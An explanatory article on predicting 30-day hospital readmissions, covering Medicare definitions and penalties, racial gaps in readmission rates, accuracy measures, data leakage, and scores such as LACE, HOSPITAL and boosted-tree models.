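# Predicting 30-day hospital readmission, and how accuracy differs by race

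## What a 30-day readmission is and why hospitals try to predict it

A 30-day readmission is a return to hospital within 30 days of leaving one. It is common among older Americans. In *Incorporating Medicare Advantage Admissions Into the CMS Hospital-Wide Readmission Measure*, Kyanko, Sahay and colleagues (2024) counted 11.0 million hospital stays between July 2018 and June 2019 by people aged 65 or over on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for that age group. An unplanned readmission followed 15.5% of those stays. Some patients come back because their illness got worse in a way nobody could have prevented, and others because something went wrong around discharge, such as being sent home with two conflicting medication lists or without a follow-up appointment.

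Hospitals try to prevent readmissions with transitional care, which is help around discharge such as phone calls, early appointments, medication review and home visits. American hospitals also have a financial reason to do so, because Medicare cuts payments to those with excess readmissions. Hospitals rarely have enough staff to give transitional care to everyone, so they may use a statistical model to estimate each patient's chance of readmission from their record, and start with the patients at highest estimated risk. If the estimates are less accurate for one racial group than for another, some of the help goes to the wrong people, and patients in that group repeatedly miss out on care.

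### Which stays and which returns count

The 30 days are counted from discharge after an initial hospital stay, called the index admission. The federal regulation behind the payment cuts, *Payment Adjustments Under the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, defines a readmission as an admission to the same or another hospital within 30 days of discharge. This definition leaves many details open, and anyone who builds a model must settle them first.

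Most American studies use definitions from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. In the CMS hospital-wide measure, as Kyanko and colleagues describe it, an index admission is a stay in an acute care hospital by a patient aged 65 or over who left alive and did not transfer to another acute care hospital. CMS excludes stays for psychiatric illness, rehabilitation or medical treatment of cancer, and stays in which the patient left against medical advice. Only the first unplanned return within 30 days counts as the readmission, but that return can also be a new index admission.

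Other researchers define readmissions differently. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in 30-Day Hospital Readmissions Among US Adults* (Rodriguez-Gutierrez, Herrin and colleagues, 2019) excluded index admissions that came less than 30 days after another hospital stay. It also excluded returns within a day of discharge, because they were probably continuations of the same stay. If a patient goes home on 1 March, is back in hospital from 15 to 20 March, and is admitted again on 10 April, the CMS rules count two readmissions, one for each of the first two stays, while the stricter rule counts only the one on 15 March.

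A scheduled operation three weeks after discharge doesn't indicate bad care, and counting it as a readmission would give hospitals a reason to delay procedures that patients need. CMS therefore uses diagnosis and procedure codes to separate planned returns from unplanned ones, following rules described in *Development and Validation of an Algorithm to Identify Planned Readmissions*. Organ transplants, maintenance chemotherapy and rehabilitation always count as planned. Any other return counts as planned only if it includes a procedure on a list of those usually scheduled and the main diagnosis is neither an acute illness nor a complication of care. The rest are unplanned readmissions. The rules have since reached version 4.0 and still work this way. *Development and Temporal Validation of a Discharge-Based Administrative Data Risk Model*, for example, applies them to returns after surgery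 for endometrial cancer.

To test the rules, the developers had nurses and doctors read the charts of 634 readmissions at seven hospitals, then weighted the results to national proportions. Version 2.1 was right about 94.7% of the returns it labelled unplanned, but only 51.6% of those it labelled planned. Many of the errors involved heart procedures. The rules classed 44 returns with a diagnostic cardiac catheterisation as planned, but according to the charts only 11 were. The developers partly intended this lean towards the planned label. When experts thought a procedure was planned about half the time, the developers put it on the planned list so that hospitals would not be blamed for scheduled care. In every 100 returns, roughly four unplanned ones are left out of the count of unplanned readmissions and five planned ones are wrongly included. A more recent chart review, in *A probabilistic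 approach to enhance the efficiency of case finding*, found a similar accuracy for the unplanned label, at 94.1%.

An unplanned readmission is not necessarily avoidable. The developers did not try to identify avoidable readmissions, reasoning that even experts with the full chart cannot do so reliably. Recorded readmissions are also a poor measure of need, because they leave out patients who needed hospital care but never got a bed.

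One of the exclusions removes patients who leave against medical advice, a group at unusually high risk. Tan, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Hospital Discharge Against Medical Advice With Readmission and In-Hospital Mortality*, examined nearly 20 million admissions and found that these patients had about twice the odds of readmission, after adjustment for other differences. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) Excluding them is fair when the aim is to judge a hospital, which had no chance to arrange a proper discharge, but harder to defend when the aim is to find people who need a phone call. Yet the Duke University health system team that built a readmission score into its electronic records also left these patients out, as *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record* describes.

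CMS can see a return to any hospital because it receives all the bills, but a single hospital usually sees only returns to its own beds. The Duke team counted returns within its own system. *Predicting 30-day readmission using DRG-based hospitalization data* reports a rate of 13.0% across 62,106 stays, which covers one hospital and includes both planned and unplanned returns. The paper cautions against reading this as a rate for the whole population. In South Korea, about 60% of patients who came back within 30 days of spinal surgery went to a different hospital from the one that operated, according to *Trends in degenerative lumbar spinal surgery during the early COVID-19 pandemic*. That figure will not carry over to American medical patients, but a hospital that uses only its own records will still label patients who return elsewhere as not readmitted, and a model trained on those records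 will learn from the wrong labels.

Death causes a similar error. A patient who dies at home on day ten can no longer be readmitted, so statisticians call death a competing event. A yes-or-no outcome records this patient as "not readmitted", the same as patients who recovered, so a model can learn to give low scores to some of the sickest people in the hospital. One remedy is to count readmission or death as a single outcome. *Assessing the impact of social determinants of health on predictive models* does this on the grounds that an early death after discharge also points to poor care. However, the resulting score no longer predicts readmission alone.

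Small changes in the definition of a readmission can greatly change the rate. For older patients in Stockholm, *Readmission After Geriatric Inpatient Care* reports a rate of 12.6% at 30 days, 8.0% at 14 days, and 3.1% if only returns to the same department count. Published rates can't be compared without checking how each team counted readmissions.

### The Medicare penalty

The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP) has cut payments to hospitals with excess readmissions since October 2012. CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* lists six covered conditions and procedures: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement. Maryland's hospitals are exempt from the cuts under a separate agreement.

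For each condition, CMS computes an excess readmission ratio, which is the hospital's predicted readmissions divided by its expected readmissions. The expected number is what an average hospital would have had with the same patients. The predicted number comes from a regression model that combines the hospital's own record with the national pattern. It is not the hospital's actual count, as MedPAC (2018), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, pointed out. The model pulls the estimate for a small hospital towards the average, which keeps a run of bad luck from being mistaken for bad care.

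CMS then compares the ratio with the median for a peer group. Since fiscal 2019 the peers have been hospitals with a similar share of patients who have both Medicare and full Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, so that a hospital with many poor patients is up against others like it. In outline the arithmetic is:

- excess payments = the sum, over the conditions, of (base payments for that condition) × (hospital's ratio − peer median) × a balancing factor
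- payment factor = 1 − (excess payments ÷ base payments for all stays), but never below 0.97

The balancing factor keeps Medicare's total savings the same as they would have been without peer groups. The floor of 0.97 limits each hospital's loss to 3%. But CMS notes that the cut applies to the base payment for every traditional Medicare stay that year, whatever the patient came in for.

A hypothetical hospital has 500 heart failure stays at $10,000 each, with 100 expected readmissions and 110 predicted, so its ratio is 1.10. With a peer median of 1.00 and a balancing factor of 1, its excess payments are 10% of $5 million, or $500,000. If its base payments for all stays total $50 million, it loses 1% of them. Each of the ten extra readmissions costs the hospital $50,000, five times the price of a stay, because the formula multiplies the excess by payments for all 500 heart failure stays, not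 just for the extra readmissions.

The rules have changed twice in two years. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the measures include patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of Medicare's beneficiaries. The data window also shrank from three years to two, so this year's penalties use data from July 2023 to June 2025, according to the Michigan Health & Hospital Association's summary, *CMS Releases FY 2026 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule*. CMS left Medicare Advantage payments out of the penalty calculation. It expects to penalise 2,358 of 2,832 eligible hospitals (83%), though the average penalty is small, at 0.48% of those hospitals' payments, according to the Healthcare Financial Management Association's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026).

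The second change adds a seventh condition, sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection. Under CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), hospitals will receive confidential reports for fiscal 2028 and 2029, and the measure will first affect payment in fiscal 2030. According to HFMA, the fiscal 2030 penalty will be based on discharges from July 2026 to June 2028, a period that has already begun.

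### Ranking patients and comparing hospitals

"Readmission model" can mean either of two things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Some readmission models rank patients by risk. The Duke score, for example, appears in the electronic record and informs what staff do for a patient before discharge. Other models compare hospitals. The regression used in HRRP estimates how many readmissions a hospital should have had, given how sick its patients were. It is run long after those patients have left, and staff don't use it to decide which of them to contact.

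The two tools need different predictors. CMS's sepsis measure adjusts for age, other illnesses, frailty and the severity of the infection, but it leaves out complications from the index admission. Adjusting for those would excuse the hospital for harm it may have caused. A ranking model should include them, since a patient with a fresh wound infection is at higher risk regardless of who is at fault.

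They also fail differently. When Kyanko and colleagues added Medicare Advantage patients to the hospital-wide measure, the average hospital rate barely moved, from 15.3% to 15.5%, but 1,489 of 4,500 hospitals, a third, landed in a different fifth of the national ranking. An error in a comparison tool costs a hospital money or reputation. An error in a ranking tool means that somebody goes home without help. (The hospital-wide measure feeds public reporting and not the HRRP penalty, and a hybrid version that adds data from electronic records has since replaced the claims-only one, as *Hospital-Level Nurse Communication and 30-Day Readmission in United States Acute Care Hospitals* notes.)

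### Readmission rates by race

Black patients in the United States return to hospital more often than white patients. In the standard reference, *Thirty-day readmission rates for Medicare beneficiaries by race and site of care*, Joynt, Orav and Jha (2011) studied the records of more than 3.1 million people in traditional Medicare discharged in 2006–2008 after a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. The 30-day readmission rate was 24.8% for Black patients and 22.6% for white patients.

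They also asked where the patients had been treated. They called a hospital "minority-serving" if it was in the top tenth by share of Black patients. Patients of any race at those hospitals returned at a rate of 25.5%, against 22.0% elsewhere, a wider gap than the one between the races. The heart attack figures separate the two effects:

| Readmitted within 30 days of a heart attack | White patients | Black patients |
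|---|---|---|
| Minority-serving hospitals | 24.6% | 26.4% |
| Other hospitals | 20.9% | 23.3% |

Black patients were readmitted more often than white patients at the same type of hospital, by about two percentage points. Patients of either race were readmitted more often at minority-serving hospitals than at other hospitals, by three to four points. White patients at minority-serving hospitals were more likely to be readmitted than Black patients at other hospitals. Adjusting for hospital characteristics, including signs that a hospital cares for many poor patients, did not change these patterns.

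Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues studied 467,324 index admissions from 2009 to 2014 among 272,758 adults with diabetes who had private insurance or Medicare Advantage. The readmission rate was 12.2% for Black patients, 10.9% for Hispanic patients, 10.2% for white patients and 9.9% for Asian patients. These rates are about half those in the Medicare study, as expected, because this study had younger patients, included every kind of admission and used a stricter way of counting. The gap between Black and white patients, 2 percentage points, is nearly the same in both studies.

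This study is useful because the researchers adjusted for possible explanations in stages. After they adjusted only for age, sex and calendar year, Black patients had 1.15 times the odds of readmission of white patients. Adjusting for other illnesses and insulin use lowered the ratio to 1.10. Adding details of the index admission, such as its length and whether the patient had been in hospital during the previous year, lowered it to 1.07. Household income then lowered it to 1.06, and hospital characteristics to 1.05. Together, these factors accounted for two-thirds of the excess odds, about half of that through other illnesses and insulin use, and the remaining third was unexplained.

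Hospital characteristics hardly mattered in the last step, but this probably does not contradict the Medicare study. Every diabetes model, including the first, already had a separate term for each hospital, which absorbs much of the difference between hospitals before further variables are added. The 1.15 is therefore closer to a comparison of Black and white patients within the same hospital, and the Medicare study found a gap within hospitals too.

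Newer national figures are scarce. Kyanko and colleagues analysed 11 million admissions, which would have supplied them, but did not report race because of known inaccuracies in Medicare's data. All the figures above depend on recorded race, the race or ethnicity entered in a patient's file, which is a social category and may be missing or wrong. TechTarget's *Odds of Hospital Readmission 34% Higher for Black Heart Attack Patients* reports a more recent study of just under 3,000 heart attack patients aged 18 to 55, in which 39.4% of Black patients and 28.8% of white patients were readmitted within a year. These one-year figures cannot update the 30-day numbers, but they suggest that the difference persists and is not confined to older patients.

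### How to measure a model's accuracy

When patients in one group return more often than those in another, the groups differ in base rate, the share of a group that is readmitted. This difference is a fact about patients and hospitals, and it is separate from whether a model is equally accurate for both groups. Comparing accuracy takes several measures, all of which can be calculated from one small table. In the example here, an invented model has given each of 100 patients one of four risk estimates, and 30 days have passed.

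| Predicted risk | Patients | Readmitted | Not readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| 5% | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| All | 100 | 15 | 85 |

The base rate is 15%. To act on the scores, the hospital picks a threshold and flags patients who score at or above it as high risk. If the threshold is 20%, the hospital flags 40 patients, of whom 10 are readmitted.

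- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of readmitted patients whom the model did not flag: 5 of 15, or 33%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients not readmitted whom it did flag: 30 of 85, or 35%.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who come back: 10 of 40, or 25%.

Suppose the hospital has only enough nurses to follow 20 patients, so it raises the threshold to 30%. The FPR falls to 16% and the PPV rises to 30%, but the FNR rises to 60% because nine of the 15 patients who return get no extra help. These rates changed even though the model did not, so an error rate is of little use unless its threshold is reported too.

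The AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen readmitted patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who was not readmitted, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 15 × 85 = 1,275 such pairs. The readmitted patient has the higher score in 722 of them and ties in 311. Counting each tie as half gives 877.5 out of 1,275, or 0.69. Readmission models tend not to score much higher than this. The ones in CMS's hospital-wide measure scored between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on the type of patient. Such a score is tolerable for comparing hospitals, where errors partly cancel over hundreds of patients, but much less suitable for deciding who gets a home visit.

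The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the actual readmission rates, so about 20% of patients given a 20% risk should return. The invented model is perfectly calibrated because the readmission rate in each row equals the predicted risk. Doubling every score would keep the order the same and leave the AUC at 0.69, but the model would then predict twice as many readmissions as occur. A hospital that kept its threshold at 20% would flag 80 out of 100 patients.

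A model can also be well calibrated for one group but not for another. In the diabetes study, which aimed to measure disparities rather than build a tool for hospitals, Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues fitted a model to white patients alone and used it to predict readmissions for all patients. At nonprofit hospitals, which had most of the admissions, white patients were readmitted exactly as often as the model predicted, while Black patients were readmitted 10% more often than predicted.

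## Building a model from hospital records

Developers build a readmission model from past hospital stays whose outcomes they know. For each stay, they collect what the record held about the patient and whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days. A statistical method then finds a rule that predicts readmission from the record, and the hospital applies the rule to patients who are about to leave. Developers make many of the decisions that affect the rule's quality before they use any statistics.

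### Choosing the moment and the predictors

Developers have to decide when the model will run, because it can use only what the hospital knows at that moment. On the first day of a stay, the record holds the patient's age, earlier admissions, reason for coming in and first blood tests. By the day of discharge it also holds the length of the stay, the drugs prescribed and where the patient is going next. The hospital often assigns the final diagnosis codes after discharge, when it prepares the bill.

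Predicting readmission later in the stay allows a model to use more information but leaves less time to act. Donzé, Williams and colleagues (2016) write in *International Validity of the "HOSPITAL" Score to Predict 30-day Potentially Avoidable Readmissions* that transitional care works best when it starts early in the stay. Their score, however, requires blood results from the end of the stay. Mathys, Bütikofer and colleagues (2023) studied a version meant for use near the beginning in *The Early HOSPITAL Score to Predict 30-Day Readmission Soon After Hospitalization*.

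Developers often make the mistake of training a model on the finished record, which includes billing codes that don't exist yet on the morning of discharge. If the model is meant to run that morning, it will perform better in testing than on the ward.

The hybrid version of Medicare's hospital-wide readmission measure adds 13 vital signs and laboratory values to the billing data, including heart rate, sodium and creatinine (a marker of kidney function). These values have to show how sick patients were on arrival, before hospital care could change their condition. CMS's *Core Clinical Data Elements for the Hybrid Hospital-Wide Readmission Measure* therefore specifies the first value of each. For patients admitted directly to a ward between July 2025 and June 2026, the vital signs had to come from the first two hours and the blood results from the first 24.

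Developers next turn the record into variables. There are thousands of diagnosis codes, and most are too rare to use individually, so developers group them. The early version of the Medicare measure sorted each patient's main diagnosis into one of 285 categories and reduced the other illnesses to 31 variables. Grouped diagnoses can still be misleading. When CMS's contractors tested candidate variables in 2011, they found that high blood pressure seemed to protect patients from readmission. Billing forms have limited space, and the contractors suspected that coders listed high blood pressure mainly for patients with nothing worse to report, so they dropped the variable.

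Measurements have a similar problem. A patient who arrives on oxygen may have a reassuring blood oxygen level because of the treatment. From July 2026, CMS flags these patients so that the model can account for the treatment's effect.

There are several ways to handle missing values. Donzé and colleagues treated a missing blood result as normal. CMS fills in the median when a hospital reports a value in units it can't convert. Another option is to add a yes-or-no variable for whether the value was missing. This can help prediction because doctors were probably less worried about a patient if they didn't order a test.

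Some missing data looks complete. A hospital that has only its own records will enter "no earlier admissions" for a patient who was admitted three times to a hospital across town.

### Keeping test patients out of the training data

A flexible model can memorise its training data, so developers test it on stays left out of training. Choosing those stays at random works poorly for readmissions, because the patients who matter most have many stays, which can end up in both the training and test sets. If 80% of stays go to training and 20% to testing, a patient with five stays has a 67% chance of appearing in both.

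This causes leakage, meaning that information about the test answers gets into the training data. Suppose a man with kidney failure has five stays, four of which ended in a readmission. Four of his stays go into the training set and one into the test set. His age, postcode, diagnoses and usual creatinine level are nearly the same each time, and together they identify him almost as well as his name would. The model can learn that this particular man comes back. It then predicts his test stay correctly and seems to have learned something about kidney failure, but it will not do as well with a new patient.

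Splitting the data by patient fixes this, because all of one person's stays go into either the training set or the test set. Alkayali, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility*, using 617,841 discharges of 341,824 patients at the Mayo Clinic. They divided the patients into five groups, trained a model on four, and used it to predict readmissions in the fifth. They repeated this for each group, so that every discharge had a prediction from a model trained without that patient's data.

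Developers should also split the data by time, training on older stays and testing on newer ones, because treatments, coding and patients change. This is closer to how a hospital will use the model. When the Mayo team tried it, accuracy fell slightly.

Leakage can make a model look much more accurate than it is. Most hospital stays are not followed by a readmission, so some developers balance the data by adding synthetic readmitted patients. A method called SMOTE takes a readmitted patient, finds a similar one, and creates a synthetic patient somewhere between them. *Predictive Modeling of Hospital Readmission* (Wang and Zhu, 2021), a survey of the field, describes a model built this way with an AUC of 0.974, while other studies tend to get about 0.7. Leakage seems a likelier cause than the one Wang and Zhu suggest, which is that the dataset was easier because its classes were less unbalanced.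 Only 11.2% of its patients were readmitted, which is not unusual. If a team creates the synthetic patients before splitting the data into training and test sets, many test patients will be blends of training patients.

### Logistic regression and the LACE index

Logistic regression is the standard method for a yes-or-no outcome. It gives each predictor a weight, adds up the weighted predictors, and converts the total into a probability. If *p* is the probability of readmission and *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the predictors, then

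log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. Fitting the model means finding the weights, *b*₀ to *b*ₖ, that make the outcomes in the training data most probable. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ))

which always lies between 0 and 1.

Each weight multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. In the regression behind the LACE index, an emergency admission multiplies the odds by 1.84, which would raise a patient's risk from 10% to 17%, or from 40% to 55%.

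LACE is probably the best-known readmission score. Van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues (2010), in *Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death*, followed 4,812 patients discharged from 11 hospitals in Ontario. They started with 48 variables and removed the weakest until four remained: length of stay, acuity (whether the admission was an emergency), comorbidity (other illnesses) and emergency department visits. To make the score easy to add up, they divided each weight by the smallest, 0.19 for one point of comorbidity, and rounded. An emergency admission had a weight of 0.61, about three times as large, so it earns three points.

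| LACE item | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| **L**ength of stay | Under 1 day | 0 |
| | 1 day | 1 |
| | 2 days | 2 |
| | 3 days | 3 |
| | 4–6 days | 4 |
| | 7–13 days | 5 |
| | 14 days or more | 7 |
| **A**cute (emergency) admission | Yes | 3 |
| **C**omorbidity (Charlson score) | 0 | 0 |
| | 1 | 1 |
| | 2 | 2 |
| | 3 | 3 |
| | 4 or more | 5 |
| **E**mergency visits in the six months before admission | 0 | 0 |
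| | 1 | 1 |
| | 2 | 2 |
| | 3 | 3 |
| | 4 or more | 4 |

The Charlson score has its own points:

- 1 point each for a past heart attack, disease of the arteries in the limbs, stroke or similar disease, and diabetes without complications
- 2 points each for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, mild liver disease and cancer
- 3 points each for dementia and connective tissue disease
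- 4 points each for moderate to severe liver disease and HIV infection
- 6 points for cancer that has spread

A woman with heart failure and uncomplicated diabetes is admitted through the emergency department and stays five days. She made one other emergency visit in the past six months. She gets 4 points for length of stay, 3 for the emergency admission, 3 for comorbidity (2 for heart failure and 1 for diabetes) and 1 for the earlier visit. Her total is 11, which corresponds to a risk of 14.4%. Hospitals commonly treat 10 or more as high risk, so she is flagged. If she had gone home after two days, she would have scored 9, with a risk of 10.3%, and would not have been flagged. The score does not include age.

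The cut-off of 10 doesn't come from the original paper, in which van Walraven and colleagues gave a risk for every score from 0 (2.0%) to 19 (43.7%) but no cut-off. They recommended LACE for research and quality assurance, and advised against using it for decisions about individual patients before further testing.

*Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients* reports results for 127,550 patients in Singapore, 16% of whom scored at or above the cut-off of 10. Of these, 18.4% had an unplanned readmission, compared with 4.9% of the rest. But five times as many patients scored below 10, and they accounted for about 59% of all the readmissions, so a hospital that helped only patients at or above the cut-off would have missed most of those who were readmitted.

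LACE predicts death or unplanned readmission, rather than readmission alone. Death is the easier of the two to predict, with an AUC of 0.79 in the Ontario patients, compared with 0.68 for readmission alone. The study excluded nursing home residents, people with cognitive impairment and people without a telephone, so the score was built without some of the patients who have the most trouble after discharge.

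### The HOSPITAL score and the Medicare measure

Donzé, Aujesky and colleagues (2013), in *Potentially avoidable 30-day hospital readmissions in medical patients*, introduced the HOSPITAL score, which staff can calculate before the patient leaves. LACE is harder to calculate by then because it includes the Charlson score, which relies on billing codes that in practice become available only after discharge. The HOSPITAL score uses two routine blood tests and a few facts about the stay instead of these codes.

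| HOSPITAL item | Points |
|---|---|
| **H**aemoglobin below 12 g/dL at discharge | 1 |
| Discharge from an **o**ncology (cancer) service | 2 |
| **S**odium below 135 mmol/L at discharge | 1 |
| Any coded **p**rocedure during the stay | 1 |
| **I**ndex admission **t**ype: urgent or emergency | 1 |
| **A**dmissions in the previous year: 0–1 | 0 |
| Admissions in the previous year: 2–5 | 2 |
| Admissions in the previous year: more than 5 | 5 |
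| **L**ength of stay of 5 days or more | 2 |

Scores of 0 to 4 count as low risk, 5 or 6 as intermediate, and 7 or more as high. Donzé and colleagues tested the score on 117,065 discharges from nine hospitals in the United States, Canada, Israel and Switzerland, and found an AUC of 0.72. Readmission rates in the three bands were 5.8%, 11.9% and 22.8%. By country, the AUC ranged from 0.68 in Israel and Switzerland to 0.78 in Canada.

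Those rates cover only returns to the same hospital that a computer algorithm classified as potentially avoidable. The algorithm excludes foreseeable returns, such as those for chemotherapy, and returns for illness in an organ system that had not been affected before. These make up about a third of all returns, and the study counted those patients as not readmitted. HOSPITAL's AUC of 0.72 and LACE's of 0.68 are for different outcomes, so they don't show by themselves that HOSPITAL is the better score, although Donzé and colleagues cite a Danish study of nearly 20,000 patients in which HOSPITAL did beat LACE.

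The two scores can classify the same person differently. Suppose the woman with heart failure has a haemoglobin of 11, normal sodium, no coded procedure and one admission in the previous year. She gets 1 point for haemoglobin, 1 for the urgent admission and 2 for the five-day stay. Her total of 4 counts as low risk, but her LACE score is above the cut-off.

The Medicare hospital-wide measure is also a logistic regression, but it has too many variables to calculate by hand. It divides patients into five groups (surgery and gynaecology, general medicine, cardiorespiratory, cardiovascular and neurology) and fits a separate model to each (NQF, *Measure Worksheet*, 2018). The predictors are age, the other illnesses recorded during the stay or in any admission in the previous year, and an indicator for each common main diagnosis. The version that Wang, Weiner and colleagues applied to patients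 in Maryland and Florida in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) has more than 100 condition variables.

Each hospital also has its own intercept, a term that moves the risk of all its patients up or down:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a*ⱼ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

Here *a*ⱼ is the intercept for hospital *j*. The model's purpose is to estimate these intercepts, which measure how much more or less often patients return to one hospital than similar patients return to others. Wang and colleagues used the measure without the hospital's own term to rank patients.

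CMS left race out of the predictors. It also left out where the patient went after discharge, which, like a complication, may reflect the quality of care. In models that rank patients, discharge destination is one of the strongest predictors.

### Gradient-boosted trees

Logistic regression adds up the effects of its predictors. If a long stay predicts readmission in patients with heart failure but not in those recovering from a hip replacement, the developers have to add a term for that combination themselves, whereas tree models learn such combinations from the data.

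A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "more than two admissions in the past year?" and then "going home without help?" Patients who end up in the same place get the same estimate. One small tree is crude. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of them, each correcting the errors left by those before it:

1. Give every patient the same starting estimate, such as the overall readmission rate.
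2. Calculate each patient's error, which is the actual outcome (1 or 0) minus the estimate.
3. Grow a small tree that finds groups of patients whose errors run in the same direction.
4. Move the estimates for those groups a small part of the way towards the truth.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when new trees no longer improve predictions for patients held out of training.

If the starting estimate is 15% and patients with more than two recent admissions return 30% of the time, the first tree raises their estimates slightly. This reduces the error for that group, so the next tree may correct a different error. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (Adisa, 2026) used 300 trees of up to six questions each and applied 5% of each tree's correction. These small steps keep any one tree, or any one unusual group of patients, from having too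 much influence.

Boosted trees can be only modestly more accurate than logistic regression. Adisa fitted both to the same 26 variables from a Boston hospital. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.675, and XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, had 0.696. This means that in pairs of one patient who was readmitted and one who wasn't, XGBoost ranked the readmitted patient as higher risk in about two more pairs out of every hundred.

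### Calibration and testing elsewhere

A model can rank patients well and still give the wrong risks. The Brier score detects such errors by averaging the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In Adisa's test data, 18% of stays ended in readmission, so giving every patient an 18% risk would produce a Brier score of 0.148. XGBoost, the best of Adisa's models at ranking patients, had a worse score of 0.217.

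The probable cause is that Adisa gave readmitted patients extra weight in training because they were the minority. This common adjustment increases their influence on the model, but it also inflates everyone's predicted risk. A second boosting program, LightGBM, ranked patients almost as well (0.689) and had a Brier score of 0.146, but even that is barely better than the constant guess.

Developers can often repair calibration without rebuilding the model. They take a set of patients that the model has not seen, compare predicted risks with actual readmission rates, and fit a simple correction that shifts or stretches the predictions. The correction does not change the ranking of patients, so a hospital that only wants the 20 riskiest patients on today's list can skip this step.

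Models are often poorly calibrated when used in a new place. Wang and colleagues first applied the Medicare measure's published weights to adult medical patients in Maryland and Florida, which gave predicted readmission rates of 10.5% and 10.3%. After they refitted the weights on half of the patients, the predicted rates for the other half were 14.7% and 16.5%. Refitting brings the average prediction close to the actual rate, so the published weights probably underestimated readmissions by about 30% in Maryland and nearly 40% in Florida. CMS designed those weights for people aged 65 and over, but these patients included younger adults. The refitted model's AUC was 0.74 in Maryland and 0.68 to 0.70 in Florida.

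"Tested at another site" can therefore mean two things. The Singapore study applied a finished score unchanged, which shows whether the score itself stays accurate at a new site. Refitting the weights on local patients shows that the method works in a second place, but gives little evidence of how well the finished model would work if a hospital bought it and used it as is.

### The Mayo Clinic model and a smaller rival

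The Mayo Clinic study is among the largest recent attempts to predict readmission. Alkayali and colleagues used discharges from all 19 Mayo hospitals, in Minnesota, Arizona, Florida and Wisconsin, between July 2017 and March 2024. Their 277 candidate predictors covered demographics, social circumstances, earlier use of care, other illnesses, the course of the stay, vital signs, laboratory results and medications. They left missing numerical values blank and added indicators to mark them.

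The model uses boosted trees to estimate the risk of readmission by days 7, 14, 21 and 30, and it treats death as a competing event.

The researchers added the clinical domains in stages, which raised the AUC from 0.717 for the base model to 0.790 with all the predictors. In the main analysis, the AUC at 30 days was 0.796. Calibration was excellent on average, with a predicted readmission rate of 16.5% and an actual rate of 16.3%. A yes-or-no model with the same predictors did equally well at 30 days, so modeling the timing added information about when patients return but did not improve the ranking of patients by risk.

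The team ran a test on data from elsewhere, using MIMIC-IV, a public database of stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. The database has different predictors, so they fitted a new model, which had an AUC of 0.781. Adisa's model, which uses the same database, has an AUC of only 0.696.

| | Mayo hospitals (Alkayali and colleagues) | Boston (Alkayali and colleagues) | Boston (Adisa) |
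|---|---|---|---|
| Discharges | 617,841 | 267,491 | 415,231 |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 16.3% | 15.3% | 18.0% |
| AUC, model with time periods | 0.796 | 0.781 | – |
| AUC, plain yes-or-no model | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.696 |

Some of the difference comes from comparing different kinds of model. Adisa's is a plain yes-or-no model. The Mayo team's plain model for Boston had an AUC of 0.755, and comparing these two reduces the gap from 0.085 to 0.06.

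The predictors could explain much of that. Adisa's model included no laboratory values, and the description of its 26 variables mentions where patients were admitted from but not where they were discharged to. At Mayo, adding the extra clinical domains improved performance by 0.07.

The studies also define readmission differently. Adisa set out to count only unplanned readmissions. Alkayali and colleagues count the first readmission, and their article gives no rule for excluding planned returns. Planned returns are easy to predict, because a patient in the middle of chemotherapy will almost certainly be back. The Boston results may reflect this, since the model was best at predicting returns in days 15 to 21 and many chemotherapy drugs are given in three-week cycles.

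At Mayo the pattern was reversed, and the model did best in the first week, with an AUC of 0.812. The Mayo data include admissions to transitional care and hospice. If a move from an acute bed to a transitional care bed counted as a discharge and a readmission, the model could predict that readmission almost entirely from the discharge destination. This is speculation, but a hospital should check how these moves were counted before copying the model.

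The two Boston studies also cover different sets of patients. Adisa's study uses an earlier release of the database and includes more than 1.5 times as many discharges as the Mayo team's. Its readmission rate is higher, even though it excludes planned returns, which should have lowered the rate. The studies must therefore also differ in which hospital stays they include.

Finally, the splits differ. Adisa trained on the earliest 70% of admissions and tested on the last 15%, but did not state that the split kept each patient's admissions in a single set. Leakage would, if anything, have raised the model's score, so it can't explain why the score is lower. The split is also a weaker test of change over time than it appears, because MIMIC-IV protects privacy by shifting each patient's dates by a random amount.

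This makes it hard to say how much better the Mayo model is. Adding predictors clearly helped within the Mayo data, where everything else stayed the same. But across studies, a difference of 0.06 or even 0.1 in AUC may come as much from how each study defines a readmission as from the model.

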